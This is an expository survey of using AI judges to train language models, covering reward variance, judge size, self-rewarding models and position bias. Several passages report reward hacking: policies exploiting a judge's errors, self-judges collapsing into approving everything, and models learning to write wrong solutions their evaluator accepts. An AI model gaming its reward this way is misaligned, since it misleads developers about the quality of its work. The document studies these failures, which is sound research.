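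"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, where the variance is that of the rewards given to the policy's outputs. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. A perfectly accurate preference model can improve the policy more slowly than a much less accurate one if its rewards vary less.

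To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing preference model as the oracle. They built one preference model that ranked every pair as the oracle did but gave answers similar scores. This model improved the policy significantly more slowly than models that were right on only about 60 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own answers. Across all the models, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement after one pass through the training prompts. Accuracy on pairs written by other models correlated at −0.51 with that improvement, though the figure was negative partly because of the specially built model.

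Accuracy still matters in longer training. With an inaccurate preference model, real quality levelled off sooner and could then fall, as the policy exploited the model's errors. The best preference model also varied with the starting policy.

This may explain the summary result. The accuracy test used pairs from OpenAI's dataset rather than the policy's own answers. Written reasoning also pushes labels towards 0 or 1, which requires wider score gaps and could have raised the reward variance. Lee and colleagues did not report the variance, so this explanation is a conjecture. Chance variation between two training runs could also explain the result.

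### Newer evidence on judges and policies

The experiment used small policies and short texts, with summaries of about 160 characters. A judge can compare two such summaries with the original post fairly easily, but a long report or a piece of software is harder to judge, and a small judge might miss much more. Later studies have tested newer models on longer answers, though none of the studies described below repeats the original experiment.

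Most of them use rubrics, in which the judge checks an answer against a list of criteria and the results are combined into a reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method on medical and scientific questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Their policies had 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and their judges had 3 and 20 billion. They compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. A larger model that took no part in training graded the policies.

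Policies trained on ratings beat those trained on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the larger judge. Here again, less accurate judgments trained better policies. The larger judge's ratings matched the oracle labels, a majority vote of three stronger models, less often than its verdicts did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain largely to the ratings' finer distinctions. Their training algorithm compares eight answers to the same question and learns nothing when all eight get the same reward, which happens more often with true-or-false verdicts.

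The larger judge gave a higher average score than the smaller one in 15 of the 16 matched comparisons in this experiment, but never by more than 0.034 on a scale with a maximum of 1. When the judges gave a true-or-false verdict before explaining it, the larger judge lost its advantage, and the smaller one did better in four comparisons, worse in three and tied in one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. Written reasoning had improved the Large PaLM 2 judge's labels, but this may not carry over to much weaker judges.

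Other work suggests that a judge can be too small, and that increasing its size eventually adds little. In *RANGER* (2026), which trains an agent to search graphs for information, replacing a 24-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion one made the policy substantially worse, while a 128-billion one improved it only marginally. The smallest judge gave the most generous rewards, which may have given the policy more errors to exploit. The failure was clearer in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), where policies trained with 1.7-billion-parameter judges kept earning higher rewards from them while their scores from a stronger judge fell. In *QUBRIC* (2026), three different judges produced policies of comparable quality, all much better than the supervised baseline.

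A small judge can do well when it is trained with labels from a stronger model. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.643, against 0.594 with a judge of 8 billion, and judging took less than a tenth of the time. The small judge used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, trained on 500 answers labelled by GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model. GPT-4o also graded the finished policies, so some of the advantage may reflect the probe having learned to match GPT-4o's grading.

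Experiments that change the judge's size often change its model family too. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the policies and the smaller judge came from the Qwen family, while the larger judge and the final grader were both OpenAI models. The larger judge's small advantage may therefore come partly from its similarity to the grader. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for preference models, identifies shared lineage between the policy and the preference model as an important factor in RLHF results. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using PaLM 2 for every role, but their results therefore cannot show whether a judge from another family would have done better.

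## Models trained on their own verdicts

In Google's run with identical checkpoints, the judge stayed frozen while the policy learned. Other researchers let the two change together by having a single model write answers, grade them, train on its own grades and repeat the process. Supporters argue that judging is easier than writing, that the judge improves along with the policy, and that the method doesn't need a stronger model to supply the labels.

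### The case for one model

A writer has to get every part of an answer right, while a judge has finished answers to compare and only has to pick one. Suppose a model writes a good answer with probability g, and when it compares a good answer with a bad one, it picks the good one with probability a. If it writes two answers and keeps the one it prefers, the kept answer is good with probability

g² + 2g(1 − g)a

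The share of good answers among those kept exceeds g, the share among those the model writes, by g(1 − g)(2a − 1), where a is the probability that the judge prefers a good answer to a bad one. With g = 0.3 and a = 0.7, good answers make up 30 percent of what the model writes and 38 percent of what it keeps, and training on the kept answers moves the policy towards the higher share. Even a mediocre judge is enough if it does better than chance on the model's own answers. The gain shrinks towards zero if the model almost never writes a good answer, because there are too few to select. If the model tends to prefer its own mistakes, a falls below one half and training makes the answers worse.

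Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a frozen preference model built from human labels limits how much the policy can improve, because the preference model can't improve during training and may be limited by the skill of the people who labelled the data. Grading an answer against written criteria is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions should also get better at grading.

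The third claim matters most to a developer training the strongest model available, who has no better model to use as a judge. Some evidence suggests that smaller policies can also be trained without a stronger judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on open-ended medical, scientific and research questions, using either the policy itself or a larger model as judge. The larger judges (7, 8 and 30 billion parameters) had only a marginal advantage.

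### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a pretrained Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had another fine-tuned model grade answers that people had already ranked, and kept the grades that agreed with the human ranking.

In each round of self-training, a fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model being trained wrote four answers to each. It then scored every answer three times against a rubric worth up to five points. An answer earned a point for each of the following:

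- relevance
- covering a substantial part of the question
- answering its basic elements usefully
- clear organisation
- expert quality

The model wrote a brief justification before each score, and the researchers averaged the three scores. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, discarded ties, and trained the model on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization. The updated model wrote and graded the answers in the next round.

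The paper counts three iterations, but the first was fine-tuning on seed data. The model trained on its own verdicts twice, first with 3,964 pairs and then with 6,942.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judging accuracy | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seed training | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round of self-training | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

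The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Answer length more than doubled over the same period, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and found the same upward trend.

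Judging accuracy here means how often the model agreed with human judgments. Most of the improvement came before self-training began, when training on seed examples of grading raised accuracy from 65.1 to 78.7 percent. Self-training added three percentage points. The test used answers written by people, so it doesn't measure how well the model judged its own answers, which the training depended on.

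The experiment also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to compare saved checkpoints and decide when training should stop. Claude 2 scored higher on AlpacaEval than the first two models in the table.

Self-training did little to improve mathematical performance. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 60.3 percent after seed training to 57.7 percent after the second round. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to address this weakness by having the model judge each step of a solution.

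### Training the judge as well

The preference pairs in the first method teach the model to write better answers but not to judge them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu et al., 2024) argues that the model will therefore soon stop improving or start to exploit its own errors as a judge. The paper gives the model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two of the model's own judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

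The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller Meta model, and ran four rounds. For each prompt, the model wrote seven answers and judged each one 11 times. The researchers took the answer whose scores varied most and had the model compare its judgments of that answer in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. They converted the results into Elo ratings, then trained the model to prefer its highest-rated judgment to its lowest-rated one. To keep answers from growing longer, they chose the shortest answer with a near-top score as the winner in each answer pair.

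The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent. The same procedure without the meta-judge reached 35.5 percent, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on training the judge.

The evidence that the judge itself improved is weaker. On 170 pairs for which GPT-4 had given the same verdict in both orders, the model's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.0 to 57.4 percent over four rounds, a gain smaller than the sample's margin of error of more than seven points. In a second test, the model itself picked the best and worst of seven answers. Its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 55.8 to 64.5 percent, but the version without a meta-judge reached 64.4 percent. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement did not last through later rounds.

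Wu and colleagues also tried a separate evaluator, Starling-RM-34B, an existing preference model with about four times as many parameters as the policy. It chose the answer pairs for the first round. The resulting policy had a win rate of 24.6 percent, compared with 27.9 percent when the policy chose the pairs itself. The researchers suspect that the external model favoured long answers. The comparison was direct, but it covered only one round and one external model.

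### Self-critique in current training

Developers have since used self-judging to train released models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did so in 2025 with Kimi K2. On tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report, Kimi K2 acts as its own critic and grades its work against rubrics. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data, then kept updating it during reinforcement learning with results from tasks that a program could check. Moonshot hopes that correcting the critic on mathematics and code will also make it a better judge of prose.

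*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes how another Chinese company went further and dropped conventional preference models for tasks that are hard to check. The policy network grades answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and its writing together. DeepSeek claims this makes the scoring highly robust and requires only a small set of human annotations, but it doesn't support the claim with a comparison against a separate judge.

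In smaller research projects, self-judgment often supplements another reward. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains models to reason about sound. A copy of the policy compares each of K reasoning paths with the others, and the path's self-critique reward is its average result:

R_self-critique(k) = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ r(k, j), summed over every other path j

The total reward is the outcome reward, which depends on the correct answer, plus α times the self-critique term. If three of four paths reach the right answer, all three get the same outcome reward, but the self-critique term can be higher for the one with the soundest reasoning.

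Other researchers keep the judge fixed during training. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting policy to judge the policy's use of tools during training, but uses a different developer's model to grade the final proofs in the evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts the method of Yuan and colleagues as a baseline, in which a frozen copy of the base model judges each proposed answer with a yes or no.

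### Mistakes that writer and judge share

If a model has learned that a battle took place in 1642 when it took place in 1644, it will probably write the wrong date and then approve it. Judging the date is no easier than writing it, because both rely on the same wrong information. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out more generally that the answers a model produces most easily may also be the ones it is most overconfident about when it judges. During self-training, the model repeatedly judges those same answers.

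In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own judgments of their answers to GSM8K problems, without giving them access to the correct answers. Zhou separately checked the answers against the known solutions. During training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at 20 percent.

The experiment suppressed the models' written reasoning, which is why accuracy was so low on problems that current models usually solve. A judge can't accept more than 100 percent of answers, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy can be at most 1 − accuracy, which is 80 points here but only five for a model that is right 95 percent of the time. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the policy does badly, where its developers have the most to gain from training.

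A separate judge would not have solved the problem. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted the wrong answers, and 55 percent of the wrong answers passed a panel that required judges from three families to agree. Some of these errors in judging are evidently common to language models in general, or to anyone who reads a plausible solution without working through the problem. Zhou does not establish how many were specific to the model that made them.

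There is a mathematical account of why self-training can succeed, but it concerns a different kind of verdict. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it, with no rubric or written judgment. Training then adjusts the new policy so that

log(new_A / old_A) − log(new_B / old_B) = log old_A − log old_B

where old and new are the probabilities of answers A and B before and after a round. If the match is exact, each round squares the ratio between the two probabilities. With only two possible answers, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.69 and 0.31 after one round and 0.84 and 0.16 after two. The model grows more certain of whatever it already favoured. This helps when its favourite answer is usually right, and entrenches the error when it is not.

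### A moving standard

A judge that learns with the policy may become more lenient instead of more accurate. When both roles share weights and a training objective, the reward can rise because the answers improve or because the judge accepts more of them, and nothing in the update favors better answers over a more lenient judge. *Soft-SVeRL* calls the end point always-yes collapse, where the judge approves everything, so good and bad answers earn the same reward and the policy has nothing left to learn from. The paper's experiments confirm that self-verification can damage performance if nothing counteracts the drift toward leniency.

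Wu and colleagues observed a milder version. They had successive judges score answers by the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct model to a fixed set of prompts. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds of judge training. Part of the cause was the meta-judge, which increasingly favoured the higher score when two judgments differed, picking it 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second. It also increasingly favoured the judgment shown first. In the last two rounds, the researchers trained the model only to write answers.

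*StraTA* (2026) offers more favourable evidence. It trains agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping, and has each agent flag its own problematic steps. The accuracy of these judgments, checked against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, rose from 72.6 to 90.1 percent over 50 training steps. Part of this rise could reflect a change in the steps being judged, since a better agent makes different mistakes. The self-judgments also counted for little compared with a reward for completing the task, so the agent had little to gain from judging itself too leniently.

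Short experiments may miss the failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) continued training a model on its own evaluations long after its accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator marked "Yes". Giving the evaluator the correct answer for one percent of the prompts prevented the collapse. Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds of self-training, and they list reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the task well, as an open question.

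Freezing the judge keeps its standard fixed, but it also prevents the judge from improving, and that improvement was one of the main reasons for using a single model.

Razin and colleagues showed that bunched scores can slow training even when the ranking is correct. Wu and colleagues report frequent ties on their five-point scale, with more scores approaching the maximum as the answers improved. After judge training, the model began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allowed only whole numbers. These fractional scores restored some of the distinctions the scale had lost.

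Pairwise comparison prevents a lenient judge from giving every answer the maximum score. If every comparison in *AudioRSI* has one winner, worth 1, and one loser, worth 0, the average self-critique reward is always one half. But this reward doesn't measure the overall quality of the answers, so the best of four bad answers earns as much as the best of four good ones.

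## Position bias: when the order of the answers changes the label

When a judge compares two answers, their order in the prompt can change which one it picks. Position bias is this tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt.

Researchers documented the bias soon after they began to use language models as judges. Lee and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues. In the same year, Zheng and colleagues, who introduced a set of test conversations called MT-Bench, countered the bias by having the judge evaluate each pair of answers in both orders. Shi and colleagues followed with a systematic study, *Judging the Judges* (2025). In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues summarise the study as arguing that the gap in quality between the answers significantly affects position bias, but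 the difference in their lengths does not.

### The swap test

In a swap test, the judge compares answers A and B with A first, then compares them again in a fresh prompt with B first. If it has to choose one answer each time, the test has four possible results.

| Choice when A comes first | Choice when B comes first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A wins in both orders |
| B | B | B wins in both orders |
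| A | B | First slot wins both times |
| B | A | Second slot wins both times |

The rate of changed verdicts is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different answer after the order is swapped, and so picks the same slot both times. The direction of the bias is how those pairs split between the first slot and the second.

The evidence for position bias is a lopsided split over many pairs, in which the judge's changed verdicts favour one slot more often than the other. A high rate of changed verdicts is not enough to establish it. A judge that tossed a coin would change its verdict on half of all pairs, but it would pick the first slot in both orders about as often as it picked the second slot in both orders. More generally, an unbiased judge that picks answer A at random with probability p changes its verdict 2p(1 − p) of the time, or 48 percent when p is 0.6. Testers reduce this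 randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the judge always produces its most probable token.

Lee and colleagues ran the test on their PaLM 2 judges, using the summary pairs, the detailed prompt and written reasoning.

| Judge | Same slot both times | Share of these favouring the first slot | Share favouring the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 18% | 94% | 6% |
| Small | 21% | 9% | 91% |
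| Extra-Small | 56% | 1% | 99% |

The Extra-Small judge changed its verdict more than half the time when the order of the answers was swapped. The researchers suggest that larger models are more capable and so judge more by content. The direction of the bias also differed within the same model family. The Large judge favoured the first answer, while the other two favoured the second, so a correction that penalised the first answer would have reduced the bias in the Large judge and increased it in the others.

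Bias also shrank with model size in an experiment with Meta's Llama 2 models, reported in *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (Bao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). By their measure, bias towards the answer labelled (A) on helpfulness questions was 82.3 percent for the judge with 7 billion parameters, 51.2 percent for the one with 13 billion and 37.3 percent for the one with 70 billion. Bias towards (B) stayed below 10 percent for all three. On harmlessness questions, the largest judge's bias was 18.6 percent towards (A) and 18.8 percent towards (B). Order often affected its choices, but the two biases nearly cancelled out, so a tester who looked only at the overall share of (A) verdicts would have missed them.

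Bao and colleagues also had the judge write its own answer to the question before criticising and comparing the candidates. On helpfulness, this cut the largest judge's bias towards (A) from 37.3 to 27.2 percent. On harmlessness, it halved the bias towards (B) but left the bias towards (A) roughly unchanged, so the judge became more consistent but began to favour (A).

### Three newer judges

Newer models still differ widely in position bias. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on pairs of news summaries. The judges ran at temperature zero and could answer A, B or tie. The prompt asked for a single letter, with no written reasoning.

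| Judge | Changed verdicts | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

The other changes would include pairs that the judge called a tie in only one of the two orders. Zhang and colleagues give percentages of the changed verdicts, but not of all the pairs the judges saw. They drew 1,000 pairs for their main experiments and used 800 of them to fit their statistical model. One of the counts, 908, is more than 800, so the counts very probably cover all 1,000 pairs. If so, the verdict changed on 14 percent of pairs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 33 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 91 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

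Under this prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually picked whichever summary came second. The result does not rank the three models as judges in general, because it comes from one dataset and one prompt. A judge that must answer immediately with a letter may also rely on position more than one that reasons first. The figures are not directly comparable with those for the PaLM 2 judges, which wrote out their reasoning and could not call a tie.

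*BayesJudge* describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively unaffected by position, because the estimated bias is close to zero and its uncertainty range includes zero. But the raw counts suggest a small bias, since a split as uneven as 68 to 38 would arise by chance only about once in 200 tests. *BayesJudge* also proposes that judges with different biases can cancel each other's errors. These three judges all favoured the second slot, so a simple vote among them would have kept the bias.

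### Quality against position

The statistical model in *BayesJudge* explains why close pairs are the most exposed. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. Even chances have log-odds of zero, and log-odds of 0.4 correspond to odds of about three to two. Leaving ties aside, the judge's log-odds for answer A are

- quality + position, when A comes first
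- quality − position, when A comes second

where "quality" is the judge's preference for A on its content and "position" is the advantage that the first slot confers. Suppose quality favours A by 0.4 and the first slot adds 1.0. The judge's log-odds for A are 1.4 when A comes first and −0.6 when A comes second, which correspond to probabilities of 0.80 and 0.35. Without any position bias, the probability would be 0.60 in both orders.

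Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.58, slightly closer to one half than the unbiased 0.60. Averaging the log-odds gives (1.4 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.4, which converts back to the unbiased figure exactly, because the position terms cancel. If the judge returns only its preferred answer, it picks A in one order and B in the other, so the result is a tie.

Showing a judge two answers in only one order doesn't reveal how much of its preference comes from their quality and how much from their position. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.80 in the first slot may strongly prefer A and have no position bias, or it may have the mild preference and bias in the example. It may even prefer B by 0.6 in log-odds and favor the first slot by 2.0, since that also leaves A ahead by 1.4.

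In this model, a judge that always reports its more probable verdict changes that verdict after a swap exactly when the position advantage is larger than the quality gap. This fits the link that Shi and colleagues found between the bias and the quality gap. A judge's rate of changed verdicts therefore depends on the pairs it is tested on, and the same judge can pass the swap test when the quality gaps are large and fail it when they are small. Training pairs usually come from a single policy and may be much closer in quality than the pairs in a public test.

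Which average to use depends on how strong the bias is. *BayesJudge* estimates the second slot's advantage at 0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, converted to the units of the example. In the table, the quality gap stays at 0.4 and the position advantage varies.

| Position advantage | Probability of A in the favoured slot | Probability of A in the other slot | Average probability | Probability from average log-odds |
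|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 4.7 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

When the bias is strong, averaging the probabilities removes the error but also nearly erases the preference. Averaging the log-odds preserves the preference in theory, but it is exact only if the position advantage is equally large in both orders and the judge's probabilities are accurate even near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 differ by 2.3 in log-odds, several times the quality gap in the example, so a small error in an extreme probability can outweigh that gap. Such extreme probabilities are common when the judge writes out its reasoning. Averaging plain probabilities is less exact, but these errors barely affect it. Many judges return only a letter, so the tester has no log-odds to average.

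### Remedies and their costs

Developers can address position bias by randomising the order of the answers, judging each pair in both orders and combining the results, discarding pairs whose verdict changes when the order is swapped, or having the judge score each answer alone.

| Remedy | Judge calls per pair | Label for the example pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, hard label | 1 | A or B, with equal chance |
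| Random order, soft label | 1 | 0.80 or 0.35, with equal chance |
| Both orders, average probability | 2 | 0.58 |
| Both orders, average log-odds | 2 | 0.60 |
| Both orders, discard changed verdicts | 2 | None |
| Score each answer alone | 2 | Set by the two scores |

Randomising the order of the answers is the remedy for position bias that takes the least computation. Position bias does the most damage when an answer's position is linked to something else about it, such as which policy produced it. If a developer always puts the newest policy's answer first and the judge tends to pick the first answer, the labels will favour the newest policy regardless of quality, and the preference model will learn to reward that policy's style. If the order is random, each policy's answer gets the advantage about half the time, so the systematic error becomes noise that the preference model can average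 out over many pairs.

When the order is random, the noise falls on the pairs closest in quality. With a position advantage of 1.0 and hard labels, every pair whose quality gap is below 1.0 gets a random label, and every pair with a larger gap gets the label that an unbiased version of the judge would have given. The preference model therefore learns mainly from the clear pairs. For PaLM 2 Large, random order would make about 18 percent of the labels random, and half of those would differ from the unbiased label. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the news summaries, about 80 percent of the labels would be random.

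Randomising the order also lets developers check for position bias without judging any pair twice. An unbiased judge should pick the first answer in about half of all randomly ordered pairs, so a rate of 60 percent over thousands of pairs would reveal a bias. This check detects only a net preference for one position, so it would have missed the order effects in the largest Llama 2 judge's harmlessness verdicts.

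Lee and colleagues had the judge compare each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. This takes twice as many judgments, but it corrects each label instead of relying on other pairs to balance the bias. If the judge only picks a winner, researchers can label a pair as a tie when the choice changes with the order, which trains the preference model to give both answers similar scores. Those scores are appropriate if the answers are equally good, and only slightly distorted if they are close. Researchers can also estimate a judge's order effects jointly with human preferences, as *BayesJudge* does.

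Discarding pairs whose verdict changes with the order leaves a smaller set of consistent labels. In a more elaborate version, Bao and colleagues had the judge compare each pair several times, with each answer shown first in half of the comparisons. They then took a majority vote and dropped the pair if the margin was less than two votes. With one vote in each order, this rule drops exactly the pairs on which the verdict changes. They found that extra votes kept more pairs but took much more computation, and that the additional labels did little to improve the preference model's accuracy.

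Discarding inconsistent verdicts takes more calls with some judges than with others. PaLM 2 Large would need about 2.4 calls for each label kept, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small about 4.5. At the rates in *BayesJudge*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would need at least 2.3 calls, GPT-4o-mini at least 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at least 22. The last three figures are minimums because the consistent verdicts include ties, which don't identify a better answer.

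A developer could use the second call to label a new pair instead. With 2,000 calls to PaLM 2 Large, labeling 1,000 pairs in both orders and discarding the inconsistent ones would leave about 820 labels. Labeling 2,000 pairs once each, in random order, would produce about 1,640 labels that would be the same in either order and 360 that are random. The developer couldn't tell which labels were random, but a preference model can still be trained fairly well with that much noise, so random order may be better when new answers are easy to generate. If the judge changes its verdict on most pairs, neither method recovers much, and switching to a different judge or prompt would help more.

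Discarding pairs whose label flips with the order also alters the training data. Most of these pairs have small quality gaps, so the preference model sees few examples of fine distinctions. As a policy improves, its answers tend to become harder to tell apart, and the preference model then has to score the kind of pair that was filtered out. Filtering can also make the judge look more reliable than it is. If a researcher measures agreement with humans only on the remaining pairs, the figure will usually rise because those pairs are easier.

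Scoring each answer alone removes the order of the answers, because the judge never sees two at once. For one pair, this takes two calls, the same as judging both orders, but it takes fewer calls when there are more answers. Eight answers to a prompt need eight calls, while comparing every pair in both orders needs 56. However, a judge without a second answer for comparison may give many answers the same score, as Wu and colleagues saw on their five-point scale. A prompt for scoring a single answer can also contain an order of its own.

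### Order within a rubric

Such prompts often list the possible scores with a description of each, from "Score 1" to "Score 5". This makes scoring a multiple-choice question, and Xu and colleagues tested whether the judge favours scores in certain positions on the list. Reversing the list is not enough to test this with five options, so they used ten orders: the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the five rotations of the reversed list. Each score appears twice in each position, so a judge that chose only by content would pick each position 20 percent of the time, however its scores were distributed.

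The study tested six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on four sets of stories, summaries and chatbot answers. On summaries, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option 27.8 percent of the time and the last 16.8 percent. Google's Gemma-3-27B favored the last option, picking it 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. As with pairs of answers, the direction of the bias varied from model to model under the same prompt.

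Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options barely changed the average bias, and asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by only 8 percent. Describing the scores in running prose instead of a list raised the bias by 21 percent, so the list format was not the cause. Including worked reference points at both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third, more than any other change to the prompt. For the smaller GPT-OSS model, bias fell as reasoning effort increased to a medium setting, then rose again at higher settings. Scales with three or five levels generally showed less bias than those with two or nine.

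When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria can also matter. Xu and colleagues rotated criteria such as coherence and relevance, and found a significant effect of position on the score in 58 of 60 tests. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. A judge that is unaffected by the order of the scores can therefore still favour an answer because of where the prompt lists that answer's strongest criterion.

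Position bias changed the ranking of answers even when every answer got the same prompt. The researchers ranked four answers to each prompt, once with scores from the usual fixed order and once with scores averaged over the ten balanced orders. The top answer differed on 15 to 41 percent of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias on average, but its top choice still changed on 21 to 38 percent of prompts because order raised some answers' scores and lowered others', and these effects cancelled out in the overall average.

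Some of these changes may reflect ties. A judge at temperature zero tends to give the same whole-number score for the same prompt, so several of the four answers may share the top score under the fixed order. Averaging over ten orders would separate them. The effect on training is similar, though, because the choice of order helps decide which answer earns the highest reward.

Averaging over different orders is again the remedy, and a few orders give most of the benefit. On the datasets with human ratings, averaging over ten orders improved the correlation with those ratings. Three orders gave about 70 percent of that improvement, and five gave 87 percent. Repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8 percent, because each repetition has the same bias. Random orders did about as well as the balanced set. Averaging over balanced orders produced a detectable improvement over repeating a fixed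 order in only 8 of the 12 comparisons, mostly with the more biased judges.

Xu and colleagues did not train a policy on these scores. A fixed order of options would apply the same bias to every answer in a run, so the effect on a trained policy is worth testing directly.

### A training run with consistent labels

In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) describes a small experiment that filtered AI preference labels with a swap test and then trained a model on them. The goal was to make the model's Chinese essays sound less formulaic, and three attempts using information about speech had already failed. The policy was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the judge was GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different model family. The judge first had to pass a qualifying test on pairs with known answers, and it got all 16 right.

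Qian collected 382 pairs of essays, each pair written for the same prompt and differing in length by no more than 100 characters. The judge compared each pair in two isolated runs, with the order of the essays reversed in one run. It picked the same essay both times in 307 pairs, or 80 percent, and Qian kept only these. The other 75 pairs cannot all count as evidence of position bias, because two runs may also disagree by chance.

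Of the 307 pairs, 240 went into the training set. Qian trained the policy directly on the labels with Direct Preference Optimization, at first using only 89 pairs. The judge then compared the trained policy's essays with the original model's in 24 pairs written for new prompts. It preferred the trained policy's essay in 18 pairs and the original model's in two, with four ties. The median essay length fell from 237 characters to 151, although the prompts asked for about 300. When Qian trained for longer on all 240 pairs, the median fell to 75.

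The shorter essay won in 68 percent of the 307 consistent pairs, which Qian attributes to the judge's bias towards brevity. Some of those verdicts may have been sound, since the original model's essays were often repetitive and the judge frequently cited repetition as a fault. But the policy learned to write briefly in general, well past the point where brevity helped. Training on pairs that differed by no more than 30 characters still produced a median length of only 121 characters, perhaps because a more conversational style tends to be shorter.

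Qian eventually fixed the problem by keeping the labels and adding a term to the training objective that rewards the policy for assigning a high probability to the winning essay itself. With a small weight on this term, the median essay was 156 characters long, and the judge still preferred the new essays, which had a 77 percent win rate with ties counted as half. The same judge model produced the labels and the test verdicts, and the test covered only eight prompts. The win rate therefore shows that the policy learned what this judge favours, but people might not agree with the judge.

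A swap test could not have caught the preference for brevity. Suppose the judge's log-odds for A include a third term for length:

- quality + length + position, when A comes first
- quality + length − position, when A comes second

Reversing the order changes the sign of only the position term. Averaging the two orders therefore leaves quality + length, which removes the position bias but keeps all of the length bias. *BayesJudge* suggests that its method could extend to differences in length, assuming that their effect also changes sign when the order is reversed. An ordinary preference for short answers does not change sign, because it favors the same answer in either position.

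The same is true of any fault that favors the same answer in both orders, such as a preference for confident prose or a false belief that makes a wrong answer look right. Filtering by consistency may even make such faults more common in the remaining labels. A strong preference for brevity helps outweigh the position advantage, so pairs that differ greatly in length are more likely to pass the filter. Qian does not report how often the shorter essay was ahead in the discarded pairs, so we don't know whether this happened here.

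A judge that picks the same answer in both orders for one pair may still have position bias, because the quality gap between the answers may have been large enough to hide it. The match may also be due to chance, since a judge that chose at random would pick the same answer in both orders half the time.

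## Self-preference: when the evaluator wrote one of the answers

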